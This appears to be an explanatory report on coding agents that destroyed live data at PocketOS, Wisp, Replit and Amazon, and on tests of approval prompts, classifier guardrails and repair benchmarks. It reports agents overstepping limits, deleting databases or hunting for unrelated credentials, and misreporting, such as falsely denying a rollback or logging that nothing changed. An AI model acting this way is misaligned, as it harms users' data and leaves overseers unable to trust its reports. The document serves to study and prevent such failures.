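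Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and for delegating the decision to destroy resources. TechRepublic notes that his new safeguards were extra backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, none of which changed the agent.

*How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published in July 2026 by the blogging software company Wisp, describes a later case in which a coding agent used by its team erased the company's production database. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares the structure of the live database with the structure defined in the code, and that normally changes nothing important. For the comparison, Prisma needs a shadow database, a scratch copy that it can wipe and rebuild. The agent gave the live database's address for the shadow database as well, so Prisma wiped the live one.

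The agent was running in an old working copy of the code where a developer had left production credentials, so it had access without looking for it. Wisp had restricted its official route for database changes to two safe commands, but the old copy bypassed that route.

Wisp's account is more convincing than most because it relies on records made at the time. The agent's log shows the command at 14:32:39, and the first new user account in the empty database dates from 72 seconds later. The AI Incident Database lists another case in which an agent running the newer Claude Opus 5 made the same mistake and deleted 22 tables from a personal project. That developer had given it production access and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

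| Case | Task at the time | How the agent or person reached live data | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bila, a person, June 2025 | Adding a feature | Bila's own settings pointed to production | More than 180 research protocols lost, with no local backup |
| SaaStr on Replit, July 2025 | Building an app, during a declared freeze | Development and live data shared a database | A rollback was possible, despite the agent's denial |
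| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Removing duplicates | Grigorev let the agent run infrastructure commands | AWS restored it within 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Fixing a credential mismatch in staging | The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Railway recovered it |
| Wisp, 2026 | Comparing database structures | A developer had left credentials in an old copy of the code | The command emptied every table Prisma managed |

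In all five cases, a single command could destroy live data, and nothing outside the agent or person stopped it. Separating development from production addresses that weakness, but only if the credentials are separate too. At both PocketOS and Wisp, the live system was separate from the environment where the agent was working, but a production credential stored on a developer's machine connected the two.

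### Why written instructions failed

The victims' rules failed in different ways. Lemkin's clearly prohibited what the agent did, but the agent ran the command anyway. No one has published a technical explanation of why.

At PocketOS, the rule fit the case less closely. In a later message, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but the instruction was about Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is far worse, and a sensible engineer would see that the same caution applies, but the model had to infer this itself. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

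Wisp's case shows that an agent can destroy data even when its stated plan follows a safe rule. Seconds before running the command, the agent wrote in its log that it would make "read-only checks only". Afterward it recorded that production was healthy and that it had changed nothing. A stricter instruction to avoid destructive actions probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent had already classified the command as safe.

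Crane and many news reports treated the PocketOS agent's message as a confession. The message is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a deletion produces a plausible explanation that may not describe how it arrived at the command. Wisp makes this point and advises investigators to read the log of what the agent ran. The Replit agent's false answer about rollback supports that advice.

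Written rules can still reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose an instruction prevents 999 out of every 1,000 destructive commands that an agent would otherwise run. Out of 10,000 such commands, about 10 would still run. None would succeed if the agent's only credential couldn't delete anything. The true failure rates depend on the model and the wording, and controlled tests can measure them better than a handful of disasters can. A rule that usually works is not enough to protect essential data on its own, and Crane reached the same conclusion when he called system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

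### Ordinary permission errors or a new kind of failure

Many engineers see nothing new in these deletions. Ferreira, writing about DataTalks.Club for Tom's Hardware, argued that most system administrators would spot the basic mistake of giving a subordinate such wide permissions in production. Amazon similarly attributed an incident involving its coding agent Kiro to user error.

Bila's case supports this view. He lost his data through a reset command, after a warning that all data would be lost. Prisma now blocks agents from running that command. Separate databases, limited tokens, deletion protection and tested backups are familiar remedies, and they would have prevented or reduced most of these losses, whether a person or an agent issued the command.

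Abdelwahab argues that a person typing a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift. He writes that an agent may not understand that a business depends on a particular volume, and that after a mistake it tends to continue where a person would stop and ask for help. As a Railway employee, he had an interest in directing attention to the agent, but he also described the faults in Railway's API and token setup.

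The PocketOS case is the best evidence for his view. An ordinary script stops with an error if the credentials its author gave it don't work. The PocketOS agent instead looked for another credential and used it for a purpose its owner had never intended. If a developer's computer holds ten tokens and a task needs one, a developer running a script only has to consider what that one token can do, but an agent that can search the computer might use any of the ten, including ones the developer has forgotten.

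Security teams already plan for intruders who search a computer for passwords. A coding agent that the company itself installed may now do the same during a routine task, with no attacker involved. An old token in a forgotten file used to be a modest risk because only a successful intruder was likely to use it, but the risk is larger when an agent searches those files every day.

The other cases give this argument less support. The Replit agent already had access to the live database, Grigorev gave his agent its permissions, and Wisp's agent picked up credentials from its working folder. Deleting something to get past an obstacle does recur, however. *Agent deleted databases will'y-nilly*, a user's post on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that deleted all the databases after finding a mismatch between one of them and the script for creating it. But people take this shortcut too, as Bila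 did when he followed his software's suggestion to clear a mismatch with a reset.

These accounts don't show whether agents delete live data more often than people do for the same amount of work. Nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without harm, and an agent's "confession" attracts far more attention than a person's typing error. The permission-error view best explains why the damage was possible and how to prevent it. But the PocketOS incident shows that operators who adopt this view have to treat every credential an agent could find as part of its permissions.

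## Amazon's dispute over AI tools in its own outages, December 2025 to March 2026

Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. When employees linked Kiro to an AWS outage in December 2025, the company publicly blamed a permissions error, calling it "user error, not AI error". A second dispute began in March 2026, after a week of failures on Amazon's retail website. The evidence is weaker than for the DynamoDB outage because it consists mostly of anonymous employees' accounts and internal documents on one side and short company statements on the other.

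### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers how much they are spending on AWS, failed for 13 hours in one of the company's two Regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage on February 20, 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, they said engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system, and the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings the service ran on.

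Engineers often delete and rebuild a misbehaving test system because rebuilding is quicker than finding the fault and nobody else is using the system. In production, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the sources also said that the agent's work had not gone through the approval normally required for a human engineer's work.

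Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on while working in AWS. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization before any action unless the user changes that setting. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon also called the event "extremely limited" and said no customers had asked about it.

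| Question | What employees told the Financial Times | What Amazon said | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Kiro do? | It chose to delete and recreate the environment. | AI tools were involved by coincidence. | Yes. Amazon's replies don't dispute the deletion. |
| Why was the damage possible? | Engineers let the agent work without intervention. | The engineer's role had too many permissions. | Yes. Both safeguards could have failed. |
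| How long did it last? | 13 hours | It was "brief". | Only if 13 hours counts as brief. Amazon gave no figure. |
| How serious was it? | It interrupted a system that customers use. | It affected one service in one of 39 Regions. | Yes |
| Was there a second event? | AI tools had disrupted a service at least twice in recent months. | No second event affected AWS. | Partly. The two sides disagree about where it happened. |

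Amazon denied only that a second event had affected AWS, calling that claim "entirely false." A reader could easily take this to mean that nothing had happened, but an AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. The following month, the Financial Times still attributed at least two incidents to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has described the second event in detail.

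Amazon's explanation of the first outage is also incomplete. The role limits what the agent can do, while Kiro's request for authorization separately gives a person the chance to refuse. A role with too many permissions explains why the deletion was possible, but not why nobody refused it. Either the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the request carefully, or someone had configured Kiro not to ask and the agent acted alone. Amazon hasn't said which of these happened.

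### "User error" and "AI error"

The expected damage from a task is roughly *a* × *b* × *L*, where *a* is the chance that the person or tool doing the task tries something destructive, *b* is the chance that permissions and approvals let it through, and *L* is the loss if they do. Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the outage is about what the role allowed (*b*), while the employees' claim is mostly about what Kiro did with that role (*a*).

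Suppose an engineer tries a harmful deletion in one task out of 10,000 and an agent in one out of 1,000. These rates are invented, because Amazon hasn't published real ones. If both have the same faulty role, the agent will cause ten times as many outages per task, and a hundred times as many in total if it also handles ten times as many tasks. Removing the permission to delete would stop both. So Amazon could be right that permissions were what needed fixing, as they were at Replit, even if using an agent had made the outage far more likely.

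"User error" is still a poor description of a failure that the company's systems should have contained. After the 2017 S3 outage, AWS blamed its tool rather than the engineer. It changed systems after the Cost Explorer outage too, but publicly blamed the user. The company had a commercial reason to do so. GeekWire points out that AWS sells agentic tools to its customers, which made a story about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. The employees may have had motives as well, since Amazon was cutting jobs and pressing its developers to use AI.

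Based on the published evidence, the Cost Explorer outage should be classified as an agent failure. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if its author programmed it to, and no one has suggested that the engineer asked Kiro to delete anything. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts without endorsing either.

### Peer review for production access

Amazon said it had added numerous safeguards after the outage but named only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the company didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

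The phrase could mean that a colleague must approve an engineer's access to production, or that a colleague must approve each change made there. If an agent runs 40 commands while repairing a fault, the colleague under the first rule makes one decision, before anyone knows what the commands will be. That could catch a role with too many permissions, but it wouldn't stop a deletion that the approved role allowed. Under the second rule, the colleague would see the deletion before it ran, but might miss it among the 39 other commands.

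Under either rule, another person must now approve where previously an engineer and an agent could apparently go ahead alone. This is the clearest step toward slowing down that Amazon has confirmed. The company didn't report pausing its use of Kiro, whereas AWS had kept its DNS automation off for up to eight days after the DynamoDB outage.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online store failed next, showing customers wrong delivery times at checkout on March 2. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On March 5, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details for nearly six hours, and the store reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders. Amazon attributed this outage to a faulty software deployment. In all, the site had four incidents of the highest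 severity in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the store's technology, told employees by email that the site's availability had "not been good recently". He asked them to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting on March 10. The briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI for which engineers had not fully established safeguards.

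Someone at Amazon removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw both versions of the document and that the trend went back to the third quarter of the previous year. Fortune (2026) reported that CNBC had also seen the original wording. Nobody has published the reason for the edit. The first draft may have been wrong about the role of AI, or it may have been right but embarrassing in a document likely to leak.

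Amazon then issued a correction saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

Much of this is compatible with the briefing note. AI can assist a change without writing any code, for example by telling an engineer which setting to alter. The note described a trend over several months, while the correction dealt with a few outages in one week. The Financial Times observed that the note didn't specify which incidents the group would discuss. The note and the correction do conflict on whether AI tools were a recurring factor, as in the first draft, or appeared in a single case.

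Amazon didn't say which outage involved the outdated wiki. The March 5 outage accounted for about 98% of the lost orders on the two dates with published figures, so AI advice might have contributed to nearly all of that loss or to very little of it.

Amazon's claim that this incident was unrelated to AI is only partly convincing. An engineer who read the old wiki page directly could have made the same mistake, which is presumably what the company meant. But that engineer might have noticed the page's date or a colleague's warning at the top, which an AI tool's answer can omit. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked Amazon for emphasizing that no AI-written code was involved. Still, a person decided to act on the advice, so this case fits better with the mistaken commands than with the agent failures. Amazon said it had addressed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

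### Whether AI tools made outages more common

After the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon told The Register that it had seen no "compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". It stood by this in March but gave no data that outsiders could check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

Counting incidents can't show whether AI-assisted changes are riskier than others without also counting changes. Suppose AI tools played a part in one of the week's four severe incidents, as Amazon's correction implies. If they also assisted half of all changes, an AI-assisted change was a third as likely as any other to cause a severe incident. If they assisted a tenth of changes, it was three times as likely. Four incidents are also far too few for a reliable rate, but Amazon has years of records it could use to calculate one.

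AI tools could also lead to more outages without making any single change riskier. If engineers make twice as many changes and the same fraction fail, failures double. Security consultant Lukasz Olejnik told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that the tools help engineers produce code faster but may disrupt how companies check and deploy it. He objected only to "speed for its own sake", not to using AI.

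Job cuts are a competing explanation. Amazon eliminated about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were dealing with more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes this as well. The two causes could compound each other, because fewer engineers reviewing more code would have less time for each change.

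### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

Amazon responded to the retail outages with a 90-day "code safety reset". It applied to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Treadwell said the aim was to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards. These details come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and other outlets reported.

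Engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change, according to NDTV. They also had to document the change in an internal tool, and their code had to pass automated reliability checks based on Amazon's central engineering rules. Reviewers can learn from the documentation what a change is supposed to do, which they can't always work out from the code. The automated checks can enforce a known rule on every change, but they would probably miss a mistake based on outdated advice unless someone had written a rule against it. A second reviewer who knew the system would be more likely to catch it.

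Two-person review takes a lot of time. If each of the 335 systems had ten changes a week and the extra review took half an hour per change, Amazon's engineers would spend about 1,675 hours a week on it, the work of roughly 42 full-time employees. That time would double if AI tools doubled the number of changes. A company that adopts AI to write software with fewer people has a strong reason to make such a rule temporary or to automate part of the review.

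The reset made Amazon's operations less autonomous only for systems whose changes had gone out without review. For other systems, it made the existing review stricter.

### The disputed rule on senior engineers

The Financial Times, citing Treadwell's briefing note, also reported a rule that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Ars Technica put the rule in its headline, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), and many readers probably remember the episode for that rule.

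Amazon told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers don't need this approval, and its published correction says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The two accounts conflict if the note described a rule already in force, but both could be accurate if Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon never adopted it, or adopted it in a different form.

The denial doesn't rule out the 90-day reset, because those controls depended on which system an engineer was changing, not on whether AI had helped. An engineer changing the payment system would have needed two reviews whether they used Kiro or wrote the change by hand. These controls are also easier to enforce, because they require only checking whether a system is on a list of 335. A rule for AI-assisted changes requires someone to decide how much assistance counts, and it gives engineers a reason to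 hide their use of the tools.

### After the 90 days

If the reset began around the time of the March 10 meeting, it would have ended in early June. There appears to be no public account of which controls Amazon then dropped or kept, whether outages had become less frequent, or what the longer-term safeguards involve. Present evidence therefore doesn't show that the reset led to a lasting cut in automation, though some of the extra reviews may have continued after it ended.

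Before the outages, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools at least once a week, and managers tracked how many did. The target was still in place in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*. Internal leaderboards also ranked employees by their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes. Some employees reportedly had MeshClaw, an internal agent platform, do trivial or unnecessary work to raise their totals.

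Amazon told employees that token use wouldn't count in their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it anyway (Fortune, 2026). One spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools. Such pressure is wasteful and also bad for safety, because an agent doing unnecessary work can still make a mistake, with no benefit to offset the risk.

Amazon withdrew the leaderboard that month. PC Gamer's *Amazon bins an internal AI leaderboard for its Kiro employees* quotes the company as saying the leaderboard was never "a formal or approved tool", and links the withdrawal to token costs. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* links it to employees inflating their usage. Neither article gives the outages as the reason.

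In October 2026, senior engineers revised Amazon's guidelines for software developers to emphasize results over the use of any particular tool. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), the memo explaining the change, calls measures such as token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. But it also reports that they correlate well with the results Amazon wants, and urges developers who haven't started using AI in their daily work to do so as soon as possible. Amazon hasn't announced that it dropped the 80% target.

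Even if it had, the change would be weak evidence of how much autonomy AI tools have in production, because a developer who asks an AI tool one question a week counts toward the target the same as one who lets an agent run commands on live systems all day.

Amazon's software development has meanwhile become more autonomous. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team, Velocity Labs, that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reported in November that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of a program that imitates AWS on a developer's computer. Because this was development work, an agent's mistake wouldn't have interrupted a live service. An emulator can also serve as a guardrail, because an agent can delete and recreate an environment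 there without harming customers.

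## How well guardrails work when tested

After the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon required a second person's approval for production access, and by default its agent Kiro asks for the user's approval before acting. An approval gate prevents damage only if the person refuses dangerous requests. Several experiments have measured how often people refuse them and how well software does the same job.

### How often people refuse a dangerous command

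Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. To measure how well an approval gate works, an experimenter has to know which requests are dangerous.

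Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This pattern is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many routine prompts stop reading them.

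The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than an engineer working on a live customer database would. Those who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have already been hastier than the others. The result also favored Anthropic, which was about to make automated approval the default.

A smaller independent study found people more alert. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and refused 45%, more than three times the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers. But in real work, a reviewer may see hundreds of safe requests before a dangerous one.

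Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompts were better. A second group saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. A third also saw the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. A fourth saw the same facts with the combined consequence spelled out and approved 24.2%, though the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. The extra reading raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, so reviewing 10,000 requests would take about 92 hours instead of 45.

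Few people will spend that time. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files.

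What people are asked to approve also matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but a plan comes once, and the user has a reason to read it. A company that wants a colleague to check an agent's repair would probably get more from one review of the plan than from 40 prompts in a row, provided the agent then keeps to the plan.

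### How a second model approves commands

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions. The classifier doesn't check file reads, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. It checks most other actions, including shell commands.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification can't sway the decision. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, blocking uncertain cases. If it would block the action, it checks again with longer reasoning. After a final block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves the user again.

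A guardrail can miss a dangerous action or raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless one. The quick step alone gave false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, and adding the second step cut this to 0.4%. But the second step also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second step could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

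In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting the code's shared history.

Auto mode's default rules cover the behavior that led to the loss of PocketOS's database. Anthropic's internal incident log already contained a case in which an agent met a login error and began searching files for other access tokens, and auto mode blocks that search. PocketOS was using Cursor, so this rule didn't protect it.

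In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands shown to the testers, or 89%. People had approved 800 of those blocked commands. They refused only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a typical human reviewer would have raised the total to 943. If people and auto mode had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands are hard for both to catch.

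Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm, at the level of a production system, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work.

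Guardrails perform much worse when instructions are vague. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test that Zimo Ji and colleagues ran on the early auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as canceling a job or restarting a service, and made many of them unclear about which job or service they meant. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly flagged 19.8% of the legitimate ones. It did somewhat better on requests that could affect many things at once, missing 77.6% in the broadest category compared with 94.4% in the narrowest. That helps prevent large outages, but a narrow action, such as deleting the wrong database, can also cause one.

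### From miss rates to harmful actions

The expected number of harmful actions is *N* × *d* × *m*, where *N* is the number of requests, *d* is the share that are dangerous, and *m* is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer misses. The miss rate is of little use for estimating this number without *d*, which is poorly known.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests in which agents administer servers, gives a rough idea of how often agents issue dangerous commands. A review of 16,511 commands flagged 27, or about 16 in 10,000. In most of these, the agent was looking for the test's grading files, which damages nothing. Only five, about 3 in 10,000, deleted data or switched off security protections. The example below assumes 10 dangerous requests in 10,000.

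| Reviewer | Dangerous requests missed | Harmful actions per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 |
| Paid testers, August 2026 | 86.4% | 8.6 |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 17% | 1.7 |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 11% | 1.1 |
| Auto mode, deliberately vague requests | 81% | 8.1 |

Only the two August rows come from the same set of commands, so the table isn't a ranking, but it does show how much the risk depends on volume. If a guardrail misses 17% of dangerous requests and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 10 dangerous requests gets through is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. A company whose agents make a million such requests should expect about 170 harmful actions.

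At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless requests along with 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, so roughly five in six blocks would be mistakes. A software agent can tolerate this because it tries another way when blocked, but a person who received 48 warnings, 40 of them false, would soon stop taking them seriously.

Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes in production are high. This makes sense for a few important changes that someone will read, but the testers' results give little reason to expect that a person clicking through prompts all afternoon will read them.

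### Approvers that see the effects

A command's text may not reveal what the command does. The same instruction to clean up and rebuild a program can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines its own clean-up.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, an approver that tries an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command in the workspace without network access, and records which files changed. A second model then compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

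Wu and colleagues tested agents on 682 development tasks, each with a hidden way to cause harm. Agents working without an approver caused that harm in 19.7% of tasks. Anthropic's auto mode reduced the rate to 14.8%, and Caper reduced it to 6.7%. Some of the tasks involved planted instructions rather than honest mistakes. The researchers also ran auto mode with other companies' models, so 14.8% isn't the rate for Anthropic's product as sold.

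The most useful result is a drop in false alarms. Wu and colleagues built 102 pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where the command was destructive in one version and harmless in the other. An approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. In one case, a user asked for a routine database update that would also have dropped three tables. The approver saw the database shrink from 32 to 20 kilobytes and refused. The agent then made a backup and ran only the necessary part of the update.

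Caper's approvals were fast, at about three seconds each. Its main limit is that it can restore only what is inside the copy. The PocketOS agent's deletion request did its damage on the servers of another company, Railway. Caper would have shown that the agent was trying to contact Railway, but not what Railway would do with the request.

### Clear instructions and narrower powers

Experiments show that written instructions reduce how often agents overstep, although they failed in the worst of the 2025 and 2026 deletions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code the same harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to touch. It took unrequested actions in 17.1% of cases without the statement and in none with it. The experiment covered a limited set of scenarios, and Lemkin's experience with Replit shows that instructions can still fail.

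Operations requests often leave the action, the target or the scope unclear, and a careful engineer would ask what was meant. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on requests like these, and the agents overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

Limiting what agents can do prevents harm better than asking them to be careful. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) compared repair agents that could run any command with agents limited to a fixed set of actions that software checked first. An action counted as harmful if it would make the service markedly worse for more than 30 seconds. The limits cut agent-caused harm from 77% to 4% in simulated incidents, and the restricted agents caused no observed harm in live tests. Railway also limits agents to a fixed set of actions.

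### Agents that repair live systems

A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can miss damage if it counts only finished work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested leading agents on 150 coding tasks, checking separately for success and for one particular kind of damage. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without the damage. In one task, the agent had to write a script that appended one file to another and could safely run twice. The agent met the second requirement by emptying the source file. Chen and colleagues had searched for tasks that provoke such behavior, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how agents perform in everyday work.

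Most early benchmarks for repairing live services did not check whether the agent had damaged something else while fixing the fault. Clark, Su and colleagues' *SREGym* (2026) gave agents 90 failures in running systems and checked only that the fault was gone and the system was healthy. Agents fixed between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures, depending on the agent and model.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair business applications without causing other damage. The researchers ran the applications under simulated traffic, broke them in 20 different ways and gave each agent an hour. To pass, an agent had to restore the service, make a repair that survived a restart, leave the data intact and change nothing outside a permitted list. The top scorer of the ten models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time at its best setting.

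In 448 of the 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change, most often in a part of the system unrelated to the fault. The agent made every correct change in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those still failed. In about half of those failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept adjusting settings after the repair and spoiled it. Letting the models reason for longer more than doubled the cost but raised the pass rate by less than five percentage points.

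Fu and colleagues cite a comparable test, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

Gao and colleagues' InfraBench checked the condition in which agents left systems after a repair. Across 18 combinations of agent and model, agents passed 91.5% of checks on the immediate repair, 80.9% on whether it would last, and only 38.9% on cleaning up afterward, though the last figure comes from just two tasks. In a database recovery task, many agents mistakenly treated an action as read-only, as Wisp's agent had. They destroyed evidence by opening the damaged database before copying its log, since opening it could erase the records needed for the recovery.

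The tests above all present one problem at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put agents in charge of a service for 90 minutes and introduced about 60 faults, with around six active at once. For each fault, an agent earned a third of a point for recognizing it, a third for locating it and a third for repairing it, in that order. Attempting a forbidden operation halved the score for the whole run. An agent that recognized every fault, located half and repaired none would score 50 out of 100, or 25 if it also attempted a forbidden operation.

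The best of ten methods scored 41.3. Agents recognized and located many faults but almost never repaired one in time. The conditions were harsh, because each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes and the agent could act only at two-minute intervals. Real on-call engineers seldom face six faults at once, but the large outages at AWS and Facebook involved several failures that compounded one another.

### Google's estimate from past outages

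The best-known figure for an older guardrail dates from 2019, when Czapiński and Wolafka estimated that Zero Touch Prod, Google's program to end direct human changes to production, could have prevented or softened about 13% of outages. They concluded that the savings were well above the cost of adopting the program.

It isn't entirely clear what the 13% is a share of, because the talk refers to outages "in scope" while Google's own description of the program refers to all the outages it evaluated. If the scope was narrow, the share of all outages would be smaller. In both cases, roughly seven in eight of the outages counted would have happened anyway. Google also says the relay programs through which engineers must send their commands bring new risks, since they can fail when engineers need them and their permission rules can contain mistakes.

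Operators have described individual staged rollouts but have not reported how often these rollouts contain faulty updates. At Meta, a staged rollout confined a faulty scheduler update to one data center. CrowdStrike did not say how many bad updates its new rollout stages had stopped.

### Rare disasters and whole companies

Tests measure common mistakes well, but not the rare failures behind the largest outages. If a guardrail goes through *n* independent trials without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 3/*n*. Even 3,000 clean trials, as many as Incident-Arena ran in total, would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. CrowdStrike's failure rate was perhaps one update in 40,000, and showing that a rate is below that would take about 120,000 clean trials.

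The trials would also have to include the condition that causes the failure, which CrowdStrike's tests did not.

An experiment with one agent and one reviewer also cannot show how a company will use a guardrail after adopting it. In Anthropic's August experiment, people missed about eight times as many harmful commands as auto mode did. A company that switched to auto mode and then let its agents make eight times as many requests would have as many harmful actions as before. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which is far less than an eightfold increase. But that figure counts finished changes, and an agent left to work overnight may run many commands for each one.

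## How much autonomy operators granted afterward: deployment data and surveys

Anthropic's records of Claude Code use include how long the agent works before it stops and how often users let it act without approval. These records help show whether work without approval rose or fell after the failures of 2025. They cover software development much better than the running of live systems, so the evidence about operators is mostly indirect.

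### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures autonomy by the length of a turn, which starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. Typical turns stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The longest one in 1,000 lasted about 25 minutes or more in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

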